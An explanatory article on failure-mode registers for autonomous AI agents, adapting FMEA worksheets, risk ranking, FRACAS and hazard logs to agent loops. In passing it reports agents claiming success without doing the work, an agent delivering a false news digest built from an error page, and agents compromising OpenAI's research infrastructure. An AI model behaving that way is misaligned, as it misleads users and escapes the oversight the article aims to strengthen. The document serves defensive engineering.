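# Failure-mode registers for autonomous AI agents: detection, blast radius, rollback and tests

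## What a failure-mode register is and what each entry records

A failure-mode register is a maintained list of the ways a system can fail. Each entry covers one way of failing and records how people will notice it, how much damage it can do before something stops it, how to undo the damage, who gets the warning, and which test shows that these defences work. The practice comes from safety-critical engineering, where engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheets to list how each part or function can fail and what follows. AI agents are language models that software allows to run commands, edit files and call other programs. No single standard defines a failure-mode register for them, so two teams may keep rather different documents.

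A success rate can't replace a failure-mode register because it doesn't show how an agent fails. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 75% on a benchmark. The score doesn't show whether the other quarter of its runs fail at random or in a pattern, or whether anyone can recover from those failures. An agent that reports success on one task in four without doing the work is a much worse problem than one that gives up on one task in four, but both get the same score.

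### How an autonomous loop works, and why its errors compound

A register is most needed when an agent runs in an autonomous loop. In such a loop, a program repeatedly has the agent choose an action, carries it out, checks the result and continues without a person approving each step.

Suppose an agent repairs failing software tests overnight. A trigger starts it, which can be a person, an event or, in this case, a clock at two in the morning. The harness (the ordinary software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, limits, checks and logs) sends the model the goal and the current state of the work. The model replies with an action, such as "run the tests". That reply is only text, so the harness has to turn it into a tool call. It looks up the tool, confirms that the agent has permission, runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then chooses the next action.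 Eventually a check determines whether the work counts as done. The harness writes the progress to a file because the model keeps nothing between runs. A stop condition ends the cycle when the tests pass, the money runs out or several rounds bring no progress.

*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model calls tools until it produces an answer. In the outer loop, the harness decides whether that answer is final and, if not, sends the agent back to work. A person reads the inner loop's "done", but another program reads the outer loop's. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) therefore recommends that every loop finish in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted) and never count an error or an empty budget as success. If a loop reports "finished" in all five cases, a downstream program can't tell which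 one occurred.

A person who approves each step, even inattentively, provides some check on errors. Without that person, a wrong result becomes the starting point for the next action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical sequence: the model invents a fact, the invented fact leads to a wrong tool call, and the result of that call influences later steps. If every step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps are all right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. Real steps are not independent. A good test catches some errors and improves these odds, while an undetected error makes later errors more likely because the model treats its own earlier output as fact.

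Failures can also compound slowly. Ronacher complains that coding models respond to a local failure with a local defence, and that a loop amplifies this habit by adding another small safeguard each round, until the program looks sturdier but nobody understands it. A reviewer might have approved each change.

The term "loop engineering", for building such systems, dates from June 2026, when the software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, described it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in a work also titled *Loop Engineering*, trace the term to his post and to remarks that two other well-known developers made within the same few days. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the advertising company S4 Capital claimed that its agents work unattended for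 36 to 48 hours on some coding runs, "and not making mistakes". This is a company's account of its own agents, and the part about mistakes is hard to credit without an outside check.

The labs that build the models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

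### Failure mode, cause and effect

A failure mode is the way in which something fails, such as an alarm clock not ringing at seven in the morning. The cause might be a flat battery or an alarm set for seven in the evening. The effect might be a missed train, or nothing on a Sunday.

People often confuse cause, failure mode and effect, as in "the battery failure made me late". This is harmless in conversation but not in a register, because each needs a different defence. A new battery removes one cause but not another, the evening setting. A second clock guards against the failure mode, whatever the cause. A later train reduces the effect.

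*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents an agent failure that splits the same way. A logging bug saved an error page from a web request into the agent's source material for reports. The model read the error messages in place of industry news and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). No detector fired, and the user received the analysis as a routine digest. Here the logging bug is the cause, writing a report out of an error message is the failure mode, and a misinformed reader is the effect. A team that recorded only "logging bug" would fix the bug and close the matter, but an error page that arrived by another route would still become a false report.

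The labels depend on which part of the system one is analysing. For whoever maintains the logger, saving an error page is itself a failure mode with its own causes. A register has to use one level throughout, and for an autonomous loop the useful level is usually what the agent does or fails to do.

### The fields of an entry

Each entry starts with a short, permanent identifier, such as LOOP-07, so that alerts, tests and incident reports can all refer to the same entry. The identifier stops being useful if someone renumbers the list or reuses an old number for a new failure.

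Each entry states the failure mode in one sentence that describes something an observer could see happen, such as "The agent runs the same failing command again." "Agent unreliability" is too vague to use because it could describe any failure, and no test could show that it was absent.

A usable entry names a cause that a person could change, and it separates known causes from suspected ones. "Model error" is too vague to explain a failure. One failure can also cause another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a tool error that causes a reasoning error as the agent tries to recover, which then leads to an endless loop. In such cases, the entry for the endless loop should give the identifier of the entry for the tool error.

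The effect field describes what happens outside the agent, and to whom, if none of the defences work, for example "customers receive a second invoice". A common filler here is "degraded performance", which doesn't specify what happens or who is affected.

Severity ranks a failure's effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* bases its ratings on the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had at the time and whether people could detect the failure before harm occurred. It presents the ratings as its own illustrations and claims no empirical validation for them. Because a register already has separate fields for detection and rollback, severity should arguably cover only the harm that would occur if nothing intervened. Otherwise a team can rate a dangerous failure "low" because of an alarm that later turns out not to work. Under either definition, a rating of "high"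 is of little use without the reason for it.

A detection signal is an observable measurement or event that shows a failure mode is occurring. For example, *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, a page of operating advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes as a trigger. The numbers are debatable, but anyone can tell whether they have been reached. "Monitor closely" is a typical example of an entry that is too vague, because it gives no measurement or threshold and two people looking at the same screen could disagree about whether anything was wrong.

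An entry needs a signal that measures the right thing. Lulla and colleagues searched public software projects for agents that actually ran in loops, and found runs that GitHub had marked as successful although the agent step had never started or had ended without doing the work. One project had logged 6,290 runs of an issue-sorting agent, and none of the runs they checked had reached the agent. A register that used GitHub's green tick as its signal would have recorded the agent as healthy for months. Macedo ranks checks from deterministic ones (an exit code, an expected output) at the top, down through rules, delayed results from the field and a second model's opinion, to a person's approval at the bottom. He warns against treating a model's opinion as a deterministic check. An entry can state which kind of check its signal relies on.

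An alert is a message that a detection signal sends to a named person or program that has to act on it. AWS asks for a primary and a backup contact, and for alerts that state which condition has been met. Addressing an alert to "the team" or to a channel that everyone has muted does not meet this definition. Practitioners told Lulla and colleagues about notification fatigue and about reviewers so overloaded that they approve actions without properly checking them, so an alert that fires too often can be as ineffective as one that never fires.

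Blast radius is the most damage one failure can do before something stops it, given the system's permissions, speed and limits. A rough upper bound is the harm per action times the actions per minute times the minutes until the stop. With the AWS trigger, an agent that acts once a second will have taken 900 actions before the 15-minute condition can fire, and at least half of them will be errors if the rate counts actions. That delay is reasonable for the trigger's stated purpose, telling staff when to switch to manual work, but the trigger would be a poor choice as the only safeguard on an agent that sends payments. A blast radius entry should be specific enough for someone to dispute, such as "at most 900 emails, to addresses already on the customer list", rather than just "limited".

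Containment is a limit that keeps a failure from spreading, such as a narrow permission, a spending cap or an automatic stop. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats it separately from reliability, assuming that agents will fail and considering how well the surrounding system keeps a failure from causing damage. The entry should give the limit, its value and the component that enforces it. A prompt instruction to be careful with money is not a limit, because the agent may not follow it. In freeCodeCamp's *How to build a production safe agent loop*, ordinary code enforces the limit by ending the loop when the run passes a fixed maximum, regardless of what the model outputs.

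Rollback means returning a system to an earlier known good state. If the rollback field says "restore from backup", it must also identify the backup, the steps, the time they take and what they fail to restore. For actions that cannot be undone, the field needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the original, such as a refund or a correction notice. In the false digest case, deleting the saved error page would repair the next report, but the person who had read the last one would still need a correction.

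The tests field should cover detection, containment and rollback, mostly through fault injection and regression tests. Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see whether the system detects, contains and reverses it. A regression test is one that the team reruns after every change to check that a known failure has not returned. To be usable, the field needs each test's name, expected outcome and last result, which an entry such as "Tested before launch" omits.

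An owner is one named person with the authority to change the harness. The last field in the entry is the date last checked, which needs the model and harness versions beside it so that readers can tell whether the system that was checked is still the one running.

### An illustration: the agent that retries the same failing command

In *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026), Osmani offers a workable rule for a loop that is making no progress. If the same command has run a third time and nothing has changed since the second, it is probably time to stop. The hypothetical entry below, with invented limits, builds on this rule.

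| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | LOOP-07 |
| Failure mode | The agent runs the same failing command again without changing the command or anything it depends on |
| Cause | Known: the error message omits the reason (a missing package). Suspected: the harness drops earlier attempts from what the model sees |
| Effect | The overnight run spends its budget, the tests stay broken and other repairs wait until morning |
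| Severity | Low: money and delay, no loss of data |
| Detection signal | Same command, exit code and output three times in a row within one task |
| Alert and recipient | Command, count and task link to the on-call engineer; to the backup engineer after 30 minutes |
| Blast radius | Three wasted calls if the counter works; otherwise 40 turns or 20 dollars, inside one disposable copy of the code |
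| Containment | The harness refuses a fourth identical call and ends the task as "stalled"; separate caps of 40 turns and 20 dollars; no access to live systems |
| Rollback | Delete the copy and start again from the last saved version; the money is gone |
| Tests | Fault injection: a dummy command that always fails with the same message. Expected: three calls, one alert, end state "stalled". Rerun after every change of model, prompt, tool or harness |
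| Owner | The engineer in charge of build tools, by name |
| Date last checked | 1 October 2026, with model and harness versions |

The blast radius has two values, one for when the counter works and one for when it doesn't. The second is the right one for planning, and it exists only because the turn and spending caps don't depend on the counter. Loops without working caps can get expensive. Lulla and colleagues cite a report of a loop monitoring automated builds that used roughly eight million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure model usage) in 48 hours.

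### From first draft to revision

An entry begins with a failure that someone has seen or can imagine. The best way to imagine failures is to go through the agent's loop step by step, asking what would happen if the trigger fired twice, the check passed on an empty result, or last night's progress file was out of date. The drafter writes the failure mode first and marks unknown fields as unknown, which is more useful than a plausible guess because it shows the next person where to look.

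The engineer then runs the test, which usually leads to changes in the draft. Suppose the test for LOOP-07 reveals two problems that weren't apparent from the draft. First, the counter never reaches three when the engineer runs the dummy command, because the output contains the time of day and no two results are identical. The harness has to strip the time before it compares them. Once that is fixed, the counter also stops agents that are doing nothing wrong, such as one that checks every minute whether a slow installation has finished. The entry therefore needs an exception for commands that wait on something.

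Someone other than the drafter should review the result. Osmani argues that one agent should do the work and another should check it, because a model judges its own work too leniently. The same reasoning seems to apply to engineers.

After that, the entry can become out of date. A change in the surrounding software can be as good a reason to reopen it as a change of model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic explained two months of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, the problems came from three separate faults in the harness, not from the models. One fault came from a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it on every turn from then on, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. This is close to the suspected cause in LOOP-07, but a team that reran its tests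 only for new models would not have rerun the LOOP-07 test.

Improvements in new models can also make an entry out of date. The S4 Capital executive told Digiday that current models set up their own groups of cooperating agents, whereas his developers used to write detailed instructions for this. A counter that tracks each agent separately doesn't detect a problem when five agents each run the same failing command twice.

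### Documents that resemble a register

A taxonomy sorts failures into kinds. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups them by whether they appear in an agent's reasoning, in the control of its sequence of steps (including when it ends) or in its actions. In the retry example, the failing command would fall under action and the endless repetition under control. Published taxonomies are useful for a first draft of a register, but they have no owners, thresholds or dates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also pairs each of six kinds of failure with symptoms, a means of detection and a remedy. Its remedy for endless loops includes "hard limits", but a textbook can't set those limits because they depend on whose money the agent is spending and what the agent can access.

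An incident log is a dated record of things that happened. It may hold ten incidents that all belong to one register entry, and a register may include failures that have never occurred. The raw record of a loop's activity is more basic than either. In freeCodeCamp's design, for example, it is a ledger of every turn, and the program can add lines but not remove them. Safety engineers also keep a similar document called a hazard log, a running record of a system's hazards, their controls and whether each hazard has been closed. It is organised by source of harm rather than by way of failing.

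An organisation's risk register is more general than a failure-mode register. *Risks of agentic systems*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, describes one with 46 risks. Each risk is tied to a part or capability of an agent, to one of three broad failure modes (the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, a tool malfunctions) and to at least one resulting hazard, and each comes with recommended controls. One of the risks is "insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour". An organisation can reasonably consider that when it decides what to deploy, but no measurement could trigger an alert for it until a team had broken it down into several narrower failure modes.

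A runbook holds the instructions for the person responding to an alert. AWS recommends that it include the trigger conditions, manual steps, credentials, contacts, expected completion times and criteria for returning to automatic operation. It also recommends walking through the steps every quarter and carrying them out in full, away from live systems, twice a year. A register entry can link to the runbook instead of repeating its details. AWS's warning about storage applies to both documents, because nobody can read them during an agent outage if they are stored in a system that depends on the agents.

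## The FMEA worksheet: how engineers list and rank failures

The failure-mode register comes from the worksheet used in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). If engineers also rank the listed failures by severity and likelihood, the method is called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). The US military published a procedure for FMECA in 1949. NASA's contractors used versions of it during the Apollo programme, carmakers adopted it in the 1970s, and hospitals followed in the 1990s.

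Much of the later practice follows MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which replaced a 1974 standard for ships and a 1977 standard for aircraft. The department withdrew it in August 1998, according to standards.ie's *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980), and never replaced it, though military and space engineers still use it. The standard excludes software, so applying its method to an AI agent falls outside its scope.

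### The columns of the worksheet

Before filling in any rows, the analysts define what counts as a failure of each item, using measurable performance and allowable limits, and choose the lowest level of detail they will examine. They also draw a block diagram of how the parts depend on each other, which they later use to trace the effects of failures.

Engineers can then take a hardware approach or a functional approach. The hardware approach lists physical parts, usually from the smallest up. The functional approach lists what each item has to do and how each output could go wrong, usually from the whole system down. The Department of Defense recommends the functional approach when engineers can't identify individual hardware items. It is also the only practical approach for an AI agent, because nobody can yet list the parts of a language model that might break and say what each one does.

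The department's sample block diagram shows an air compressor with sensors that can shut it down. The invented row below describes a similar machine on a ship.

| Column | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Identification number | 3.2.1 |
| Item | Oil pressure sensor |
| Function | Signals low oil pressure so that the control unit stops the motor |
| Failure mode and cause | Sends a normal reading when the pressure is low; corroded contact |
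| Mission phase | Compressor running |
| Local effect | No low-pressure signal |
| Next higher effect | The control unit keeps the motor running |
| End effect | If the oil also leaks, the compressor seizes and the ship has to abandon its mission (double failure) |
| Failure detection method | None: the gauge shows a normal reading |
| Compensating provisions | Design: a separate temperature sensor also stops the motor. Operator: checks the oil level by hand every four hours |
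| Severity class | II, critical |
| Remarks | At each overhaul, lower the pressure on purpose and confirm that the motor stops |

Analysts fill in the failure mode column by comparing each function with a list of typical failure conditions. The item may operate too early, fail to operate when it should, operate intermittently, fail to stop when it should, lose its output or produce a degraded one. A last category covers anything specific to the system. The list applies to agents almost unchanged. An agent that retries a broken command all night has failed to stop, and a news digest written from an error page is a degraded output.

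The worksheet has three columns for effects because a failure affects each level of the system differently. The local effect is on the item itself, the next higher effect is on the assembly that contains it, and the end effect is on the whole system. In the retry example from the previous section, the local effect is a repeated command, the next higher effect is that the run uses up its budget, and the end effect is that other repairs wait until morning. If the worksheet recorded only the end effect, readers couldn't see where a limit might interrupt the sequence.

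The detection column records how an operator would discover the failure, or "none" if there is no way to do so. Analysts also classify what the instruments show as normal, abnormal (which reveals the fault), or incorrect (which comes from a broken instrument). The sensor in the table gives an incorrect indication, as did the green ticks on GitHub that Lulla and colleagues found on runs in which the agent had never started.

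Analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system. If a failure can't be detected, however, they also have to work out what would happen if a second one occurred. A broken sensor, for example, can go unnoticed for months and do no harm until the oil leaks. Similarly, an agent's spending cap can silently stop working with no effect on a normal night, so analysts have to consider the overspending and the failed cap together in the entry for runaway spending.

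The compensating provisions column lists design features, such as backup units and relief valves, and operator actions that cancel or reduce the effect of a failure. A register splits this column into containment and rollback. The Department of Defense also wants analysts to consider what happens if the operator responds wrongly, which is easy to leave out. For example, an operator who restarts a stalled agent without deleting the faulty progress file will get the same stall again.

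The severity class reflects the worst potential consequence of a failure. Class I (catastrophic) covers a possible death or the loss of a weapon system such as an aircraft or ship. Class II (critical) covers severe injury, or major damage that ends the mission. Class III (marginal) covers minor injury, or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission. Class IV (minor) covers failures that lead only to unscheduled repairs. Where these definitions don't fit, the contractor must write equivalent ones and get the customer's approval. A team with an agent would need to do the same, because corrupted customer records don't clearly fit any of the four classes.

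The FMEA worksheet has no column for blast radius. For a hardware part such as a compressor, the block diagram already shows it, because the part can damage only what it is connected to. An agent's blast radius depends on its permissions, which an administrator can widen without changing the design, so a register for agents has to record it separately.

### Why safety-critical fields use the worksheet

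FMEA makes engineers work out how a design could fail while it is still on paper and easy to change, rather than after someone has been hurt. In its foreword to the standard, the Department of Defense concedes that the greatest criticism of FMECA has been its limited use in improving designs, and it blames analyses done too late or in isolation from the designers. It prefers a rougher analysis that is ready in time for a decision to a thorough one that is finished afterward. A team that drafts its register after launching an agent has missed the easiest time to narrow the agent's permissions.

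Analysts also use the worksheet to identify single failure points, which are items whose failure brings down the system because no backup or alternative procedure compensates for it. They mark each one on the worksheet and collect them in a separate list, so a reviewer can find them without reading every row. An agent's single failure points may not be obvious from the number of components. For example, when a second agent reviews the first agent's code as a backup, both may well make the same mistake if they run on the same model.

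Finally, the worksheet leaves a record that other people can check, and a reviewer who disagrees can point to a particular row and test. When a class I or class II failure mode stays in the design, the contractor has to justify accepting it by describing the design features that make the failure unlikely, the tests that would detect it, the inspections and the history of similar designs. For every recommended action, the file must contain either evidence that someone carried it out or the reason for not doing so.

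FMEA starts from things that fail, so critics object that it can miss accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work as intended.

### The criticality number

Once the rows exist, analysts rank them, because no project can fix everything at once. The Department of Defense uses a criticality number for each failure mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

- λ (lambda) is the failure rate of the part, from all causes, usually per hour.
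- t is the operating time, in hours or in operating cycles.
- α (alpha) is the failure mode ratio, the fraction of the part's failures that take this particular form. If the analysts have listed every failure mode of the part, the ratios add up to 1.
- β (beta) is the probability that the failure mode, once it occurs, leads to the loss that its severity class describes. It is 1 for a certain loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable one, at most 0.1 for a possible one, and 0 if there is no effect.

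Suppose the oil pressure sensor fails at a rate of 2×10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 50,000 hours, and the mission lasts 10 hours. The expected number of failures per mission is then 2×10⁻⁴. If 30% of them are false normal readings (α = 0.3), the expected number of false normal readings is 6×10⁻⁵. If half of those lead to a seized compressor (β = 0.5), the criticality number is 3×10⁻⁵, or about three seized compressors in 100,000 missions.

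To rank a whole item, analysts add up the numbers for its failure modes within one severity class. In the department's example, a part has a base rate of 0.1 failures per million hours. Multiplying this by adjustment factors for application (1.5), environment (40) and quality (1.2) gives 7.2 failures per million hours. The part has two critical failure modes, with α of 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.5 for both. Over a one-hour mission they contribute 1.08 and 0.72 per million, for a total of 1.80. A third failure mode accounts for half of the part's failures but doesn't count toward this total because it belongs to class IV.

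The results are less exact than they look, because β is always the analyst's judgement, and so is α when no failure data exist. The department says the numbers should be used only to indicate relative priority.

### Why an AI agent has no stable failure rate

The failure rate, λ, is the hardest of the four quantities to apply to an agent. Engineers can use a failure rate for a sensor because they have watched many nearly identical sensors fail under known conditions and can expect the next one to behave similarly. The military had a handbook of these rates for electronic parts. No comparable handbook seems to exist for agents, and there are good reasons to doubt that one could stay accurate for long.

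One reason is that the agent keeps changing. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists version drift among fifteen hidden failure modes, discusses regressions that updates introduce, and argues that existing benchmarks give little insight into stability, reproducibility or drift. Even with the same model, a new prompt or a harness bug can change the rate overnight, as happened with Claude Code.

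An agent's failures also depend heavily on what it is working on. A ship's cargo has no effect on a corroded contact, but an agent may handle one code repository well and fail repeatedly in another because of a misleading comment. If a hundred copies of the agent read that comment, they may all fail at once. Multiplying an average failure rate by hours of operation would badly underestimate the chance of this. The ratio α also suits agents poorly, because the α values add up to 1 only if the list of failure modes is complete, and nobody has a complete list for an agent.

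Teams can still count failures, but it takes many runs to establish a low rate. If an agent has completed *n* independent runs without a given failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 clean runs, for example, the failure might still happen in one run out of a hundred. To show that it is rarer than 3×10⁻⁵ per run, the figure in the sensor example, a team would need about 100,000 clean runs. The team would also have to restart the count after any change that could affect the result.

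For cases without failure rates, the Department of Defense offers five levels of likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely). Analysts plot the level against the severity class on a grid and deal first with the failures that are both likely and severe. The levels measure a failure mode's share of the item's overall probability of failure, with A above 20% and E below 0.1%. A "frequent" failure mode of an item that almost never fails is therefore still rare. For an agent whose overall probability of failure is unknown, a plain count would be more informative, such as "3 in 1,200 runs, current model and harness", placed beside the severity class instead of multiplied by it.

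### The risk priority number and its defect

Many industries rank failures with a risk priority number (RPN) instead. A team scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 each and multiplies the three scores. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect, so the worst possible RPN is 1,000.

Ranking by RPN can put a mild, common failure above a serious, rare one. Suppose an agent might email confidential files to a stranger. The team scores this 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, for an RPN of 90. The agent also leaves untidy comments in the code, which the team scores 3, 6 and 6. That gives an RPN of 108, so a team working in RPN order would fix the comments before the email risk.

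Good detection can hide a severe failure in the same way. Quality Digest (2020) compares two manufacturing failures with the same occurrence score of 8. One has a severity of 10 and a detection score of 3, and the other has a severity of 3 and a detection score of 10. Both have an RPN of 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. Carmakers knew this and had a separate rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its RPN.

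The underlying mistake is to multiply numbers that only show an order. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that a score of 4 on such a scale is worse than a 2, but not twice as bad. Relabelling the top two severity grades from 9 and 10 to 12 and 15 would keep the grades in the same order and change nothing about either failure, but the leaked files would then score 12×2×5 = 120 and move ahead of the comments.

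The multiplication also produces an uneven scale. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the second highest is 900. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, a failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has the same RPN, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first RPN but only 24 to the second. The effect of a higher severity score therefore depends on how common the failure is and how easy it is to detect, which makes little sense.

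### The action priority table

The car industry has since dropped the multiplication. In April 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US body, and the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA), the German carmakers' association, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaces the RPN with an action priority. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the team must find an action that improves prevention or detection if the priority is high, should find one if it is medium, and can choose whether to do so if it is low. SAE International (2021) added the method to its FMEA standard, J1739.

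Teams still give the same three scores, but they look up the result in a table. AIAG and VDA (2019) assign each of the 1,000 possible combinations a rating of high, medium or low, giving the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The table rates the leaked files (9, 2, 5) as medium and the untidy comments (3, 6, 6) as low, which reverses their order. Of the two manufacturing failures that tied at 240, it rates the lethal one high and the annoying one medium.

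A team also can't lower the priority rating just by discussing it. According to an AIAG errata sheet (2020), the rating stays the same if the team takes no action.

For an agent, however, the table still relies on occurrence, the least certain of the three scores. A failure with the maximum severity gets a low priority if the team gives it an occurrence score of 1, the lowest, whatever its detection score. That is defensible for a part with decades of field data, but for an agent a 1 usually means that nobody has seen the failure yet. The older rule of attending to every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 therefore seems safer.

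### Whether two teams produce the same list

Better ranking doesn't help with a failure that is missing from the list. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested how consistent the lists are. Two teams at two English teaching hospitals separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, which can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team included at least one senior doctor, senior nurse and senior pharmacist. Both teams followed the same ground rules, had a leader and a facilitator who stayed out of the discussion, and set every score by consensus.

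| | Team one | Team two |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps in the process map | 8 | 10 |
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Failures that the other team also listed | 17 | 17 |
| Range of RPNs | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 |
| Total RPN of the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures with an RPN of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |
| Recommendations (9 shared) | 26 | 39 |

Shebl gives the overlap as 17%, which counts the 17 shared failures against all 100 entries, but they make up 34% of each team's list. Together the teams named 83 different failures, so a hospital with only one team would have missed 33 of them.

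The teams' rankings differed even more than their lists, and no failure appeared in both teams' top five. Many organisations act on every failure above a fixed RPN. At a threshold of 168, team one would have had three failures to fix and team two would have had 34. At 200, team one would have had none. The teams agreed on the basic steps of the process, though team one, which included a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step. People seem to notice failures in the parts of a process that they know.

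The study covered only two teams and one process, so it can't show how consistent FMEA is in general, and Shebl couldn't match the members' experience exactly. But the teams had better guidance than most would get, which makes their disagreement harder to dismiss.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had thought of, although one had listed doses given at the wrong time. An omitted dose is a failure to operate when required, which is the second condition on the military checklist. A team that had gone through that checklist for each step would probably have found it.

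The teams also scored severity and frequency much higher than the incident reports indicated. This is weaker evidence against the teams, because they were predicting what a failure might do, while the reports covered only past incidents, and staff don't report every incident.

The method also takes a lot of staff time. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, reviewed published hospital studies and found that one analysis took an average of eight 90-minute meetings with eight people, or 96 hours of staff time. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, cites that figure as a warning to medical laboratories. For a register, having two people draft separately and merge their lists would probably be a better use of those hours than having one group debate whether a severity is 6 or 7.

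### Language models that draft the analysis

Attempts to automate this work predate language models. *Failure modes and effects analysis automation* (Kamhieh, Cutts and Purves, 1988) described a NASA program that would help Space Station designers do the clerical work, collect knowledge about failures and trace how they spread. It was a knowledge-based system, which relies on facts and rules that people enter.

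A language model can draft rows from ordinary documents. *From Documents to Database* (2025), a paper on failure modes of industrial equipment, proposes, as a next step, giving such a system existing FMEA databases as well as reference documents, and using models that can also read equipment drawings. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) covers several frameworks in which a model proposes failure modes, causes and effects. It finds that they speed up writing and suggest failures that may be new to the team, but that they estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, and that a person has to validate the results.

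Much like the models, the hospital teams were useful for suggesting failures but unreliable at scoring them. A model is therefore a reasonable choice for an extra draft, especially if the team has it apply the list of typical failure conditions to every function. The team should write its own draft first, because a plausible list makes it harder to think of what the list omits. If the same model drafts the register and runs inside the agent, it may overlook the same things in both roles. Published FMEA tables for AI systems are another source of candidate failures, but their scores apply to other systems.

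### FRACAS: correcting the worksheet with observed failures

No drafter will think of every failure, so engineers connect the worksheet to a closed-loop failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Someone reports a failure and the conditions in which it occurred. An engineer finds the cause, if possible by reproducing the failure, and changes the design or procedure. Engineers close the report only after someone verifies that the change works.

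People tend to skip verification. The Department of Defense defines a corrective action as a documented change that someone has implemented and validated, so a merged code fix with no test doesn't qualify. The department also requires analysts to repeat the FMEA for any part of the design that has changed, since a fix can introduce new failure modes.

Someone should also check each report against the worksheet and add a row if none matches. In the hospitals, the first report of an omitted dose would have led to a new row, and later reports would have shown that the failure was common. If a row already exists, the report may still contradict it. The failure may occur more often than its score implies, or the listed alarm may not have gone off, so that a customer noticed the problem first. If the alarm failed, the engineer has to investigate that as well as the original failure.

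This loop suits agents fairly well because they fail often enough to provide data quickly and the harness already logs every action. The reports need to include the model and harness versions so engineers can tell whether a failure returned after a fix or came from a version without it. They also need the full input, since an agent given the same task twice may fail only once. For the same reason, one successful rerun doesn't verify a fix. Engineers have to repeat the run enough times that an unbroken series of successes is unlikely to be luck. If the failure occurred in one run out of five, 14 clean runs in a row would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

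## The Nimrod hazard log: entries left open before a fatal accident

A hazard log applies the FRACAS rule, that an entry stays open until a fix is verified, to dangers that haven't caused a failure yet. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as fuel that can reach a hot pipe. A hazard log starts from the harm and traces back to anything that could cause it, even if every part works as intended, whereas an FMEA worksheet starts from a failing part or function and traces the effects forward.

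An agent that repairs software tests but also holds a password for the live customer database is a hazard in this sense, even if it has never run a wrong command. An FMEA row such as "the agent deletes records from the wrong database" covers only one of the ways the password could cause harm. Engineers therefore tend to use both an FMEA and a hazard log. *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, ends its FMECA procedure with an update of the hazard log.

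### What the log records

A typical hazard log entry gives the hazard, its causes, the accidents it could lead to, the controls, the evidence for those controls and a status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* describes an arrangement in which one administrator makes all the changes and everyone else can only read the log. The status shows whether an entry is new, awaiting confirmation of its controls, or ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a British test met when any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it was worth.

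Each hazard starts as open and should stay open until someone has shown that its controls work. A long list of open hazards is normal early in a project. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* advises engineers never to delete a hazard. If a hazard is no longer relevant, an engineer marks it as such and closes it, so later readers can find out why it was closed.

The log lasts as long as the system and supplies most of the material for the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If the log entries lack evidence, the safety case lacks it too.

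### Who requires hazard records

Contractors who follow MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, track each hazard's risk, controls and status, the evidence that the controls worked, and who accepted the remaining risk. UK Defence Standard 00-56 requires military suppliers to keep a hazard log and make a safety case. Under ISO 14971, makers of medical devices keep a file that links every hazard to its control and to separate checks that the control exists in the device and that it works.

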